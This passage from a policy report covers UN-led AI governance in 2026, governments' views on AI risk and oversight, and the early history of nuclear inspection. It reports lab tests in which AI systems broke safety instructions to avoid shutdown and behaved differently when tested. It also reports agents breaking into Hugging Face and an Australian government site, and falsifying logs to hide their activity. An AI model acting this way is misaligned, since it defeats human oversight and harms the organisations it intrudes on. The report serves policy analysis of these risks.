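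The economic findings were much less certain. Employment had fallen roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members took the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on work. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differed by a factor of ten.

Some errors in the executive summary suggest that the Panel worked in a hurry. The summary says that automated laboratories discover materials ten times faster, but the body says only that they process ten times as much data, which is a smaller achievement. The summary also turns a figure about new kinds of jobs in the United States since 1940 into a statement about jobs in general since 1945. These errors do not affect the findings on safety, but they make the summary less careful than the body.

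### Severe risks and loss of control

The Panel's central warning is that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members described two ways this could happen. People with little skill could use AI for cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons. Developers and users could also lose control of an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards goals with little supervision.

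On the second danger, the members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a good result would not show that it was safe. The Panel judged that existing oversight does not cover such failures well.

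The Panel also pointed to a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers when the work took up to two hours, though the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Some forecasters expect such a feedback loop, which would leave less time to find and fix problems with controlling AI.

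The evidence that systems sometimes disobey is stronger than the evidence that disobedience will end in catastrophe. Researchers usually build laboratory tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a model's resistance to shutdown in a test does not prove that it could resist in a real data centre. The executive summary contains neither an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is nor the word "existential". Bengio kept close to the report when he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa went further, saying that the risks "to our species" were too high. Their statements accompanied the report's release but were not part of the text that members had agreed on by consensus.

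The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. This is an argument for preparing institutions early, but it does not establish which ones. Governments could respond with national testing, stricter liability or an international agency.

### What the Panel could not establish

The largest gap is in access to information. Some laws require companies to disclose safety information, but government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", the members wrote, and the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods. Without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, confidence in a model's safety depends on its developer's goodwill. The Panel has the same limited access as everyone else outside the companies,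 and resolution 79/325 gives it no way to obtain more.

Members acknowledged other limits. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal employment, so its findings may not apply to the places where most of the world's workers live. Little is known about what happens when many AI agents interact. Methods for testing agents are immature, and there is no common standard for studying people's use of AI systems without invading their privacy.

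The Panel called AI verification an open challenge too, but it meant checking that a system works as its makers intend, not that a state or company keeps an agreement. Progress on one task would not complete the other, since inspectors could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether a model running on them was deceiving its testers.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills and institutions, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency at the meeting. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, count these among the foundations on which the next Secretary-General should build. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy,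 an advocacy group that proposed an international AI panel to the UN in 2023.

These were the Secretary-General's initiatives, not decisions by governments. Guterres, for example, was still describing the fund as a proposal in November. None of the four concerned the testing of frontier models or access to them.

In January, Camelli and de Mooij had urged governments to use the first two Dialogues to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single document with six annexes that states could negotiate and carry out. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. They warned against spending the two days on scripted national statements. But the Assembly had designed the Dialogue for discussion, and states would have to give someone a mandate to negotiate such a roadmap. The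 2027 consultations come closest to such a mandate.

### A test case

Suppose a company in California announces that its newest model may be able to break into the computers that run power grids. The company has not released the model, but its employees are using it. An outside body might want to see the test results, send experts to the laboratory or delay the release until the experts have finished.

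| Who | Ask for data | Enter a facility | Order a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Yes, but the company can refuse | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | Participants can raise questions at the yearly meeting | No | No |
| Secretary-General | Yes, but only as an appeal | No | No |
| General Assembly | Can recommend that states obtain data | Can recommend that states allow entry | Can recommend a delay |
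| Security Council | Can oblige states to act, unless a permanent member vetoes it | The same | The same |
| US government | As far as US law allows | As far as US law allows | As far as US law allows |

The Panel could consult outside experts informally, and it might ask the company to talk to it. If the company agreed, the Panel could publish a brief on models of this kind. If it refused, the Panel would have to work from news reports and whatever the company had published. The Dialogue might not meet for months. If the company said it was developing the model for the armed forces, the matter would fall outside both bodies' mandates.

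The Security Council formally has more power, but it would first have to decide that the model threatened international peace, and the United States could veto any binding measure against an American company. In practice, the company and the US government would make the decision.

Something similar happened in April 2026, two months after the Panel's members took office. Frontier developers, working with large technology and financial firms, began using unreleased models to search for flaws in important software. Within weeks the models had found many previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Because attackers could use the same ability to find and exploit flaws, the developers kept the models from the public and gave access only to selected organisations. The Panel described the episode in July, after the developers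 had chosen who would have access, and said it showed the "decisive role" of developers in questions of safety and governance.

The developers did not necessarily choose badly, since holding the models back gave defenders time to repair their software. But a country outside the selected group had no say in the choice and no independent way to learn how dangerous the models were. With the companies' cooperation, a shared testing service could have given it that information, so an oversight agency would be needed only if a company or its government refused to cooperate.

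### The Bridgetown summit

On 16 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, reporters asked Guterres whether world leaders should hold a summit on AI during the General Assembly the following week. According to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), he replied that there was no time to prepare one, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment". In the meantime, he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails.

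The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Governments, companies, scientists and campaign groups took part. The organisers hoped to identify principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system. They did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules, Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported.

Guterres worded his call for a multilateral framework in two ways. According to allAfrica, he said the summit was calling on states to "begin discussions". According to the news agency AFP, he asked them to develop the framework within the next year, with independent and credible oversight. A government could meet the first request by attending a meeting, but the second would require an agreed text by November 2027.

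He gave more detail about the contents than about the institution. States would share safety measures and common terms, and make their assessments of AI systems comparable. They would be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that one country could learn from another's accident. WAM reported that he did not want a single model for every country. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. He said high-income countries now have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six.

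The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had also sought support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Panel contributed a brief on capacity-building, published the day before, which encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages because models are often less safe outside English.

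In his opening speech, Guterres said the Panel's first report showed that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", and he concluded that wider deployment required stronger safeguards, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. He turned the Panel's finding into a demand, which is roughly how a non-prescriptive body is supposed to influence policy. This works only if someone with authority takes up the findings.

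Even if governments agreed to all of Guterres's framework on time, it would not be an oversight agency. An agency needs rules, staff to check compliance, a right to enter sites or obtain records, and a procedure for reporting breaches. The framework could provide the rules. Guterres did not specify whether "independent oversight" would mean international inspectors, national testing institutes, private auditors or another panel of experts. If each country applied the framework through its own institutions, the United States and China would still oversee their own companies.

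Mottley had a different remedy for small states. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said this had to be a condition of sale. A country could write this into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. The switch would protect Barbados from a faulty system that its own banks or hospitals had bought, but it would not help if an AI agent attacked those banks from abroad. A small market may also have trouble persuading a large company to accept the condition.

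### Who will succeed Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Council's recommendation, which needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The Council held its tenth straw poll, an informal secret ballot, on 30 November. Only one of the eight candidates received nine favourable votes, according to leaked results reported in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

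That candidate was Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. She had 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes, with one permanent member against. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana also had eight, with two permanent members against. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the IAEA, had seven, with three permanent members against, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might eventually have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options", as Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reported.

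No successor has yet been chosen, and the candidates' careers offer only weak clues to their views on AI. Grossi has run the nuclear inspectorate that advocates of an AI agency most often cite, but that does not show he would want inspections for AI. Under Grynspan, UNCTAD produced the widely quoted figure that 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance, which suggests more interest in participation than in inspection. Michelle Bachelet, who has withdrawn from the race, had a clearer record. As UN human rights chief in 2021, she led work on a report that recommended moratoriums on AI systems posing a high risk to human rights.

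Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to keeping AI under control. The successor will write the progress report for the Compact's review and, if the Assembly keeps the Panel, recommend its next 40 members when the current terms end. A Secretary-General who did only the required administrative work could complete both tasks, but seems less likely to persuade the United States and China to negotiate a framework by November 2027.

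## What governments say about existential risk and about oversight

Governments would begin any talks on Guterres's framework disagreeing about what the danger is. When they adopted the Pact in 2024, they agreed that humanity faced existential risks but did not name AI as one of them. Leaders and diplomats have since spoken more openly about AI's dangers, but they worry about different ones and disagree about who should oversee the technology.

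### How bad, and how it could happen

"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome would be. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth's intelligent life or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but it was a catastrophe rather than an existential disaster because the population eventually recovered. Existential disasters include extinction, and also a world in which people survived but could never again govern themselves. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of something similar in November 2026 when he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

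The US Congress put a narrower definition into law in 2022. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, only human extinction counts as an existential outcome, so a permanent loss of self-government would not. Neither definition includes a probability, so a minister can call AI an existential risk and still think disaster very unlikely.

Three other terms describe how the harm could happen:

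- Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to design a virus.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, and they cannot reliably stop it.
- Military escalation means that armed forces' use of AI starts or worsens a conflict, as when a false alarm from an AI system leads a commander to launch missiles.

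Each of these can be minor, catastrophic or existential. One loss of control, in July 2026, was nowhere near a catastrophe. Nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

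The three risks also call for different kinds of oversight. An agency concerned with misuse could focus on testing models before companies release them. A loss of control can happen inside a laboratory long before release, so inspectors would need to see how developers train models and use them internally. Military escalation depends on weapons and command systems, which the UN's civilian AI bodies may not examine. Governments that agree AI might cause a catastrophe could therefore still want very different institutions.

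### From Bletchley to Paris

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted. The United States and China both signed it, as did India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Russia did not take part.

The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It cites misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and is especially concerned with cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not use the word "existential" or discuss military escalation. Governments probably found "catastrophic" easier to agree on, because they could sign without accepting that AI might end humanity.

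The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them and develop their own national policies, which they acknowledged might differ. They urged developers of frontier AI to be more open about their plans for managing risk, but no state accepted outside checks on its companies. Britain also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety and asked Bengio to lead it.

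This consensus weakened at the Paris summit of February 2025, where about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

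Security Council members showed similar differences at their first meeting on AI, in July 2023. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* recalls that China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. China was describing a loss of control, whereas the United States was describing misuse by governments, and China was an obvious target of that warning.

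### The General Assembly in September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face made AI a leading subject when world leaders gathered in New York in September 2026. On 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared the same day that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The declaration is probably the one whose signatories, including the European Commission, also proposed exploring an institution that could enable verification.

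The next day Guterres used his last address to the assembled leaders to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Macron and President Alexander Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls. President Donald Trump told the same audience that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and that he would not "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He added that the government would still watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

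Trump also announced a new official name for the technology, "superintelligence", according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Researchers usually reserve this word for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and many use it when warning about human extinction. But Trump's administration uses it, or the abbreviation SI, for AI in general. So a reference to "superintelligence" in an American document doesn't mean the government has accepted that AI poses an existential risk.

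### What company heads told the Security Council

On 23 September, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired a high-level Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Before its members spoke, the Council heard from four invited speakers, none of whom represented a government. Three run AI companies, and the fourth was Bengio.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the strongest words among the executives. He named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks, and said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each system it released safe, but added that managing the risks was too big a task for any one company.

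According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei asked the Council to seek "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked it to help build evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology and to establish common standards for testing models for both of the main risks he identified. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he called for stronger verification and for international reporting of serious safety incidents. An oversight agency could do all of this, but so could several smaller bodies.

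Sam Altman of OpenAI was less specific. He warned that AI systems could move faster than institutions, concentrate power in too few hands or make decisions that people no longer understood or controlled. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic governments to shape those decisions, which he said would require international cooperation.

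Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the most sceptical of talk about doom, even though another speaker's AI agents had just attacked his company. He said the "biggest risk" was the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who do not, whether they are defenders facing attackers, small companies facing large ones or most countries facing a few. He therefore favoured open-source models, along with stronger standards for disclosing incidents. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue had a commercial interest in favouring open models because Hugging Face's business depends on them, just as Altman and Amodei have an interest in how governments regulate their businesses.

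Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and that it faced "an unprecedented threat". His language was much stronger than what the panel's members had agreed on by consensus in July.

### What governments said in reply

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Xinhua's report of the meeting, summarised the main governments' speeches. Barrot said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people could understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and that companies were transparent, and should get better at preventing AI accidents.

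Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He argued that the role of the Council and similar bodies should be helping countries share good practice and build expertise at home, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme".

The Scientific Panel found that most countries could not assess a frontier model, which supports Kratsios's point about expertise. But this does not mean a global body should wait, because a shared testing service might cost these countries less than building their own.

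China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls. RMF24 noted that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. Governments would have to act on the dangers, but in the reported speeches most of them described less serious ones than the executives and Bengio did.

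On the day of the meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website with statistics on the public health system and opened non-public files there. Australia had no part in testing the agent, but its government had to deal with the result.

### The United States

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI but not all regulation. American officials argue that international regulation would slow the leading country and let governments that do not understand the technology make decisions about American companies. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that required care, and again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But he also told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations, according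 to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are compatible if he wants rules that Washington sets itself or negotiates with Beijing.

At home, the administration relies largely on voluntary promises from companies. According to the Associated Press and others, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise the work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The auditors would give outsiders some view of the companies' practices, which is more than the UN's Scientific Panel is entitled to. But if a company chooses its own auditor and can leave at will, the Accord is closer to self-regulation than to verification.

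American policy was not always so hostile to the UN. In 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China followed with its own. Tony Oweke, who helped to negotiate the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, points to both resolutions as proof that members need not wait for a scheduled review. But he calls winning American support for a larger UN role "an extremely uphill task", in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

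### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The United States rejects a global body, but during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 it agreed with China to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A commentary from China's Fudan University (2026) welcomed the visit for giving AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic talks.

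US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed an alert system for AI incidents at a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Keeping the two subjects separate was important because China wants the controls lifted and the United States regards them as essential to its lead, so combining them could have blocked both.

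Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later and agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits, which Washington named the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to create a channel for defusing serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the Dialogue would meet by November. The White House set no date for the channel to start and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

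On 10 November, Bessent said that besides the alerts, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent's remarks, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

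Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) paraphrases Xi as calling for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's public remarks describe officials holding a separate working session of the Dialogue, so the technical exchange on testing that Bessent had promised remains unconfirmed.

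The most concrete result concerned military escalation. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the November 2024 understanding in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the 2024 understanding, but VOA noted that the new one appeared in no written statement after the talks. The new understanding also leaves "major" and "involved" undefined. An officer who approves an AI system's target list in a few seconds is involved, even though he may be exercising little judgment.

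The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that having American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

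### What the incident channel would need

A hotline is useful only if each government learns about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would need technical staff to judge whether an incident had crossed it. He thought an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

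Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. If an AI agent disabled part of China's power grid, for example, Beijing would want to know within minutes whether the United States had attacked it or an American laboratory had lost control of the agent. If Beijing believed it, a warning from Washington could prevent retaliation.

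However, each government would decide what to report through the channel, and the other would have no right to examine the laboratory or its records to verify the report. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. He still saw the talks as a way to build confidence. Officials used to comparing incident reports might find it easier to agree on common tests later, although they would have to protect military and commercial secrets.

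### China

China regulates AI more closely at home than the United States does. Its rules cover algorithms and training data and require companies to label AI-generated content. Abroad, Chinese officials present themselves as supporters of international cooperation. Fu told the Security Council that countries should "attach equal importance to development and security". China has also created its own organisation for AI cooperation, WAICO.

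They argue for broad cooperation on the grounds that every country should share in AI's benefits. This position also suits China's interests, because China opposes American export controls and wants a larger part in setting global rules. In their reported speeches in September and November, Fu and Xi called for human control and cooperation but did not offer to let outsiders examine Chinese laboratories. One reason may be that foreign inspectors in a data centre would learn about China's chips, its methods and possibly its military work. The United States would have the same worry about inspections of its own data centres.

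### France, the European Union and Britain

France has gone furthest among the permanent members of the Security Council in asking for common rules. Macron promotes a set of principles called the Paris Call for AI Security. According to allAfrica, he said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Those 18 leaders represent fewer than a tenth of UN members. Macron has also proposed making market access conditional on the principles, which would make them enforceable without a global treaty. A company could ignore one small country, but probably not a market as large as the EU.

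Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control among the systemic risks they should assess. These powers show that a public authority can demand access to AI developers outside its territory if those developers want its customers. They do not cover a model that a company trains elsewhere and never offers in Europe.

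British ministers argue that safety is good for the technology. Miliband told the Council that countries would gain AI's great benefits only with regulation in place. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat or inspectors, and it decides by consensus.

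### Russia and India

Russia wants national governments to keep authority over AI. Its representative told the Council in September that minimising AI's risks meant above all keeping humans in control, and that each state should decide how to do so. He insisted that international talks be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. Consensus would give Russia a veto, and talks between governments would exclude the companies and campaign groups that take part in the Global Dialogue.

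Vadim Kozyulin, of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, gave a technical argument for the same caution. He told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban was "technically practically impossible" (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Advanced AI work may be secret, he said, the technology has many users and spreads quickly, and developers can build it into many other systems. He was giving his own view, not government policy. His objection is strongest against a general ban on AI, because inspectors who only had to monitor a few very large training runs would face fewer sites and users.

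India is more concerned with misuse and fairness. At a Security Council debate that Latvia convened on 24 November 2026, Ambassador Parvathaneni Harish called the potential misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern". He wanted the use of new technologies in conflict to respect sovereignty and international law, and humans to remain responsible for autonomous weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He also objected to technology denial, which means withholding advanced technology from other countries. An oversight agency that controlled access to chips could look like technology denial too, unless members received something in return.

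### Countries that put access first

For many governments in the Global South, being left behind is as real a danger as a loss of control. They have no frontier developer to regulate, and their hospitals, farms and schools could benefit from systems they cannot yet afford. At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley complained that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. At the November debate, Guterres likewise said that developing countries have had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies. He warned that "an AI divide" could create other divisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

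Governments with this priority can still care about safety. Saudi Arabia, which is far richer than most countries in this group, asked for training and shared expertise, and also wanted clear disclosure of AI systems' capabilities, limits and risks, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reported. A government that buys AI from abroad has good reason to want such disclosure, because it cannot inspect the developer itself.

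Access and oversight can also support each other, since officials who learn to test AI in their own languages could later staff an international inspectorate. But a country that hopes to catch up would view a limit on how powerful models may become differently from a country that is already ahead. Stokel-Walker found that governments have conflicting aims because some countries gain more than others from rapid development.

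### What existential language does

Supporters of strong warnings argue that the warnings give rival countries a common interest. If a laboratory in either country could lose control of a system that then harmed everyone, each country would benefit from the other's precautions, even if it also gained power from the other's setbacks. Altman appealed to this logic when he told the Council that competing countries that "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated before when facing a powerful new technology.

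The logic holds only if both governments believe the danger is real and fear it more than falling behind, and neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it does. Their dialogue is still evidence for a weaker version of the argument, because they have found common ground on terrorists, accidents and automated warfare, none of which requires them to believe that AI could end humanity. Talk of human survival may have helped put AI on the agenda, but narrower dangers seem to have been enough to start the dialogue.

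Critics say that discussing distant disasters takes attention from present harm. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers answered a call for a pause in AI development by pointing to the exploitation of workers, the mass use of people's data without permission and the growing power of a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion and did not test diplomacy, where ministers who discuss extinction at a two-day meeting have less time for jobs or discrimination.

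Another objection is that calling something a threat to survival changes how governments handle it. In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process "securitisation". Once an audience accepts that a threat is existential, leaders can justify secrecy and emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. The American and Chinese governments have published little about their dialogue and nothing in writing about their military understanding. Some confidentiality is sensible, since an attacker could use a detailed incident report to repeat the incident, but other countries need to read an agreement to tell whether it protects them.

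Fear of AI may also favour the leading companies, because large laboratories can afford costly licences and tests more easily than universities or small firms can. Developers of open models might be unable to meet some rules. Delangue told the Council that "fear-based narratives are not the way to make the right decisions". Aguirre wants governments to license AI systems before developers build them, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. These measures would fall most heavily on the leading companies, so not everyone who warns of catastrophe is helping them. Companies should be judged by whether they support rules that would hurt their own interests. Oweke observed that AI companies had asked governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

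### Strong words and strong institutions

Governments that use the strongest words do not consistently support the strongest institutions.

| Government or group | How it has described the danger | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Catastrophic" harm in 2023; "some bad elements" in 2026 | National expertise, a voluntary accord and talks with China |
| China | A "runaway horse" in 2023; a need for human control in 2026 | National rules and international cooperation, without inspection |
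| European Commission | A risk of "extinction" in 2023 | A scientific panel in 2023; binding regional law; a possible global institution in 2026 |
| France | Capabilities that may outrun human control | UN rules and conditions on market access |
| Finland, Norway and their partners | A need for human control | Exploring an institution that could enable verification |
| Russia | Risks that human control should minimise | National control and talks based on consensus |
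| India | Misuse of "grave concern" | International law, human responsibility and fair access |

The European Commission is the clearest example of the mismatch. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted a statement by AI scientists and executives that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then called for a body like the IPCC, which has no inspectors. The Commission backed a stronger institution three years later, in a declaration about human control.

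What a government would have to give up is a better guide to its position. The United States and China would have to admit inspectors to their most valuable laboratories, and neither supports this. Finland and Norway have no leading frontier developer, so they can propose verification while giving up little, and they would gain information they now lack. There are exceptions. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, and France to the AI company Mistral, yet both want more international rules than the United States does. Russia has no leading frontier developer either, but it defends national control as a matter of principle.

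The two governments whose consent an oversight agency most needs already say that humans must stay in control, so stronger warnings alone are unlikely to persuade them. They would also have to believe that inspections could check a rival without exposing their own secrets, a problem nuclear inspectors have worked on since the 1950s.

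## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works, and its record

In 2025 the IAEA's inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, and most governments treat their visits as routine. But states took eleven years to create the agency after the first proposal for international control, and another forty to agree on the wider access inspectors now have in most countries. Since June 2025 Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that worry them most.

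### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

The first plan was far more ambitious than the agency states later built. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. National governments would keep only the safer activities. The group doubted that inspectors alone could police rival national programmes, because the same plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

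Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added that violators should face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The United States refused to disarm until it could check on the Soviet Union, which would not open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb.

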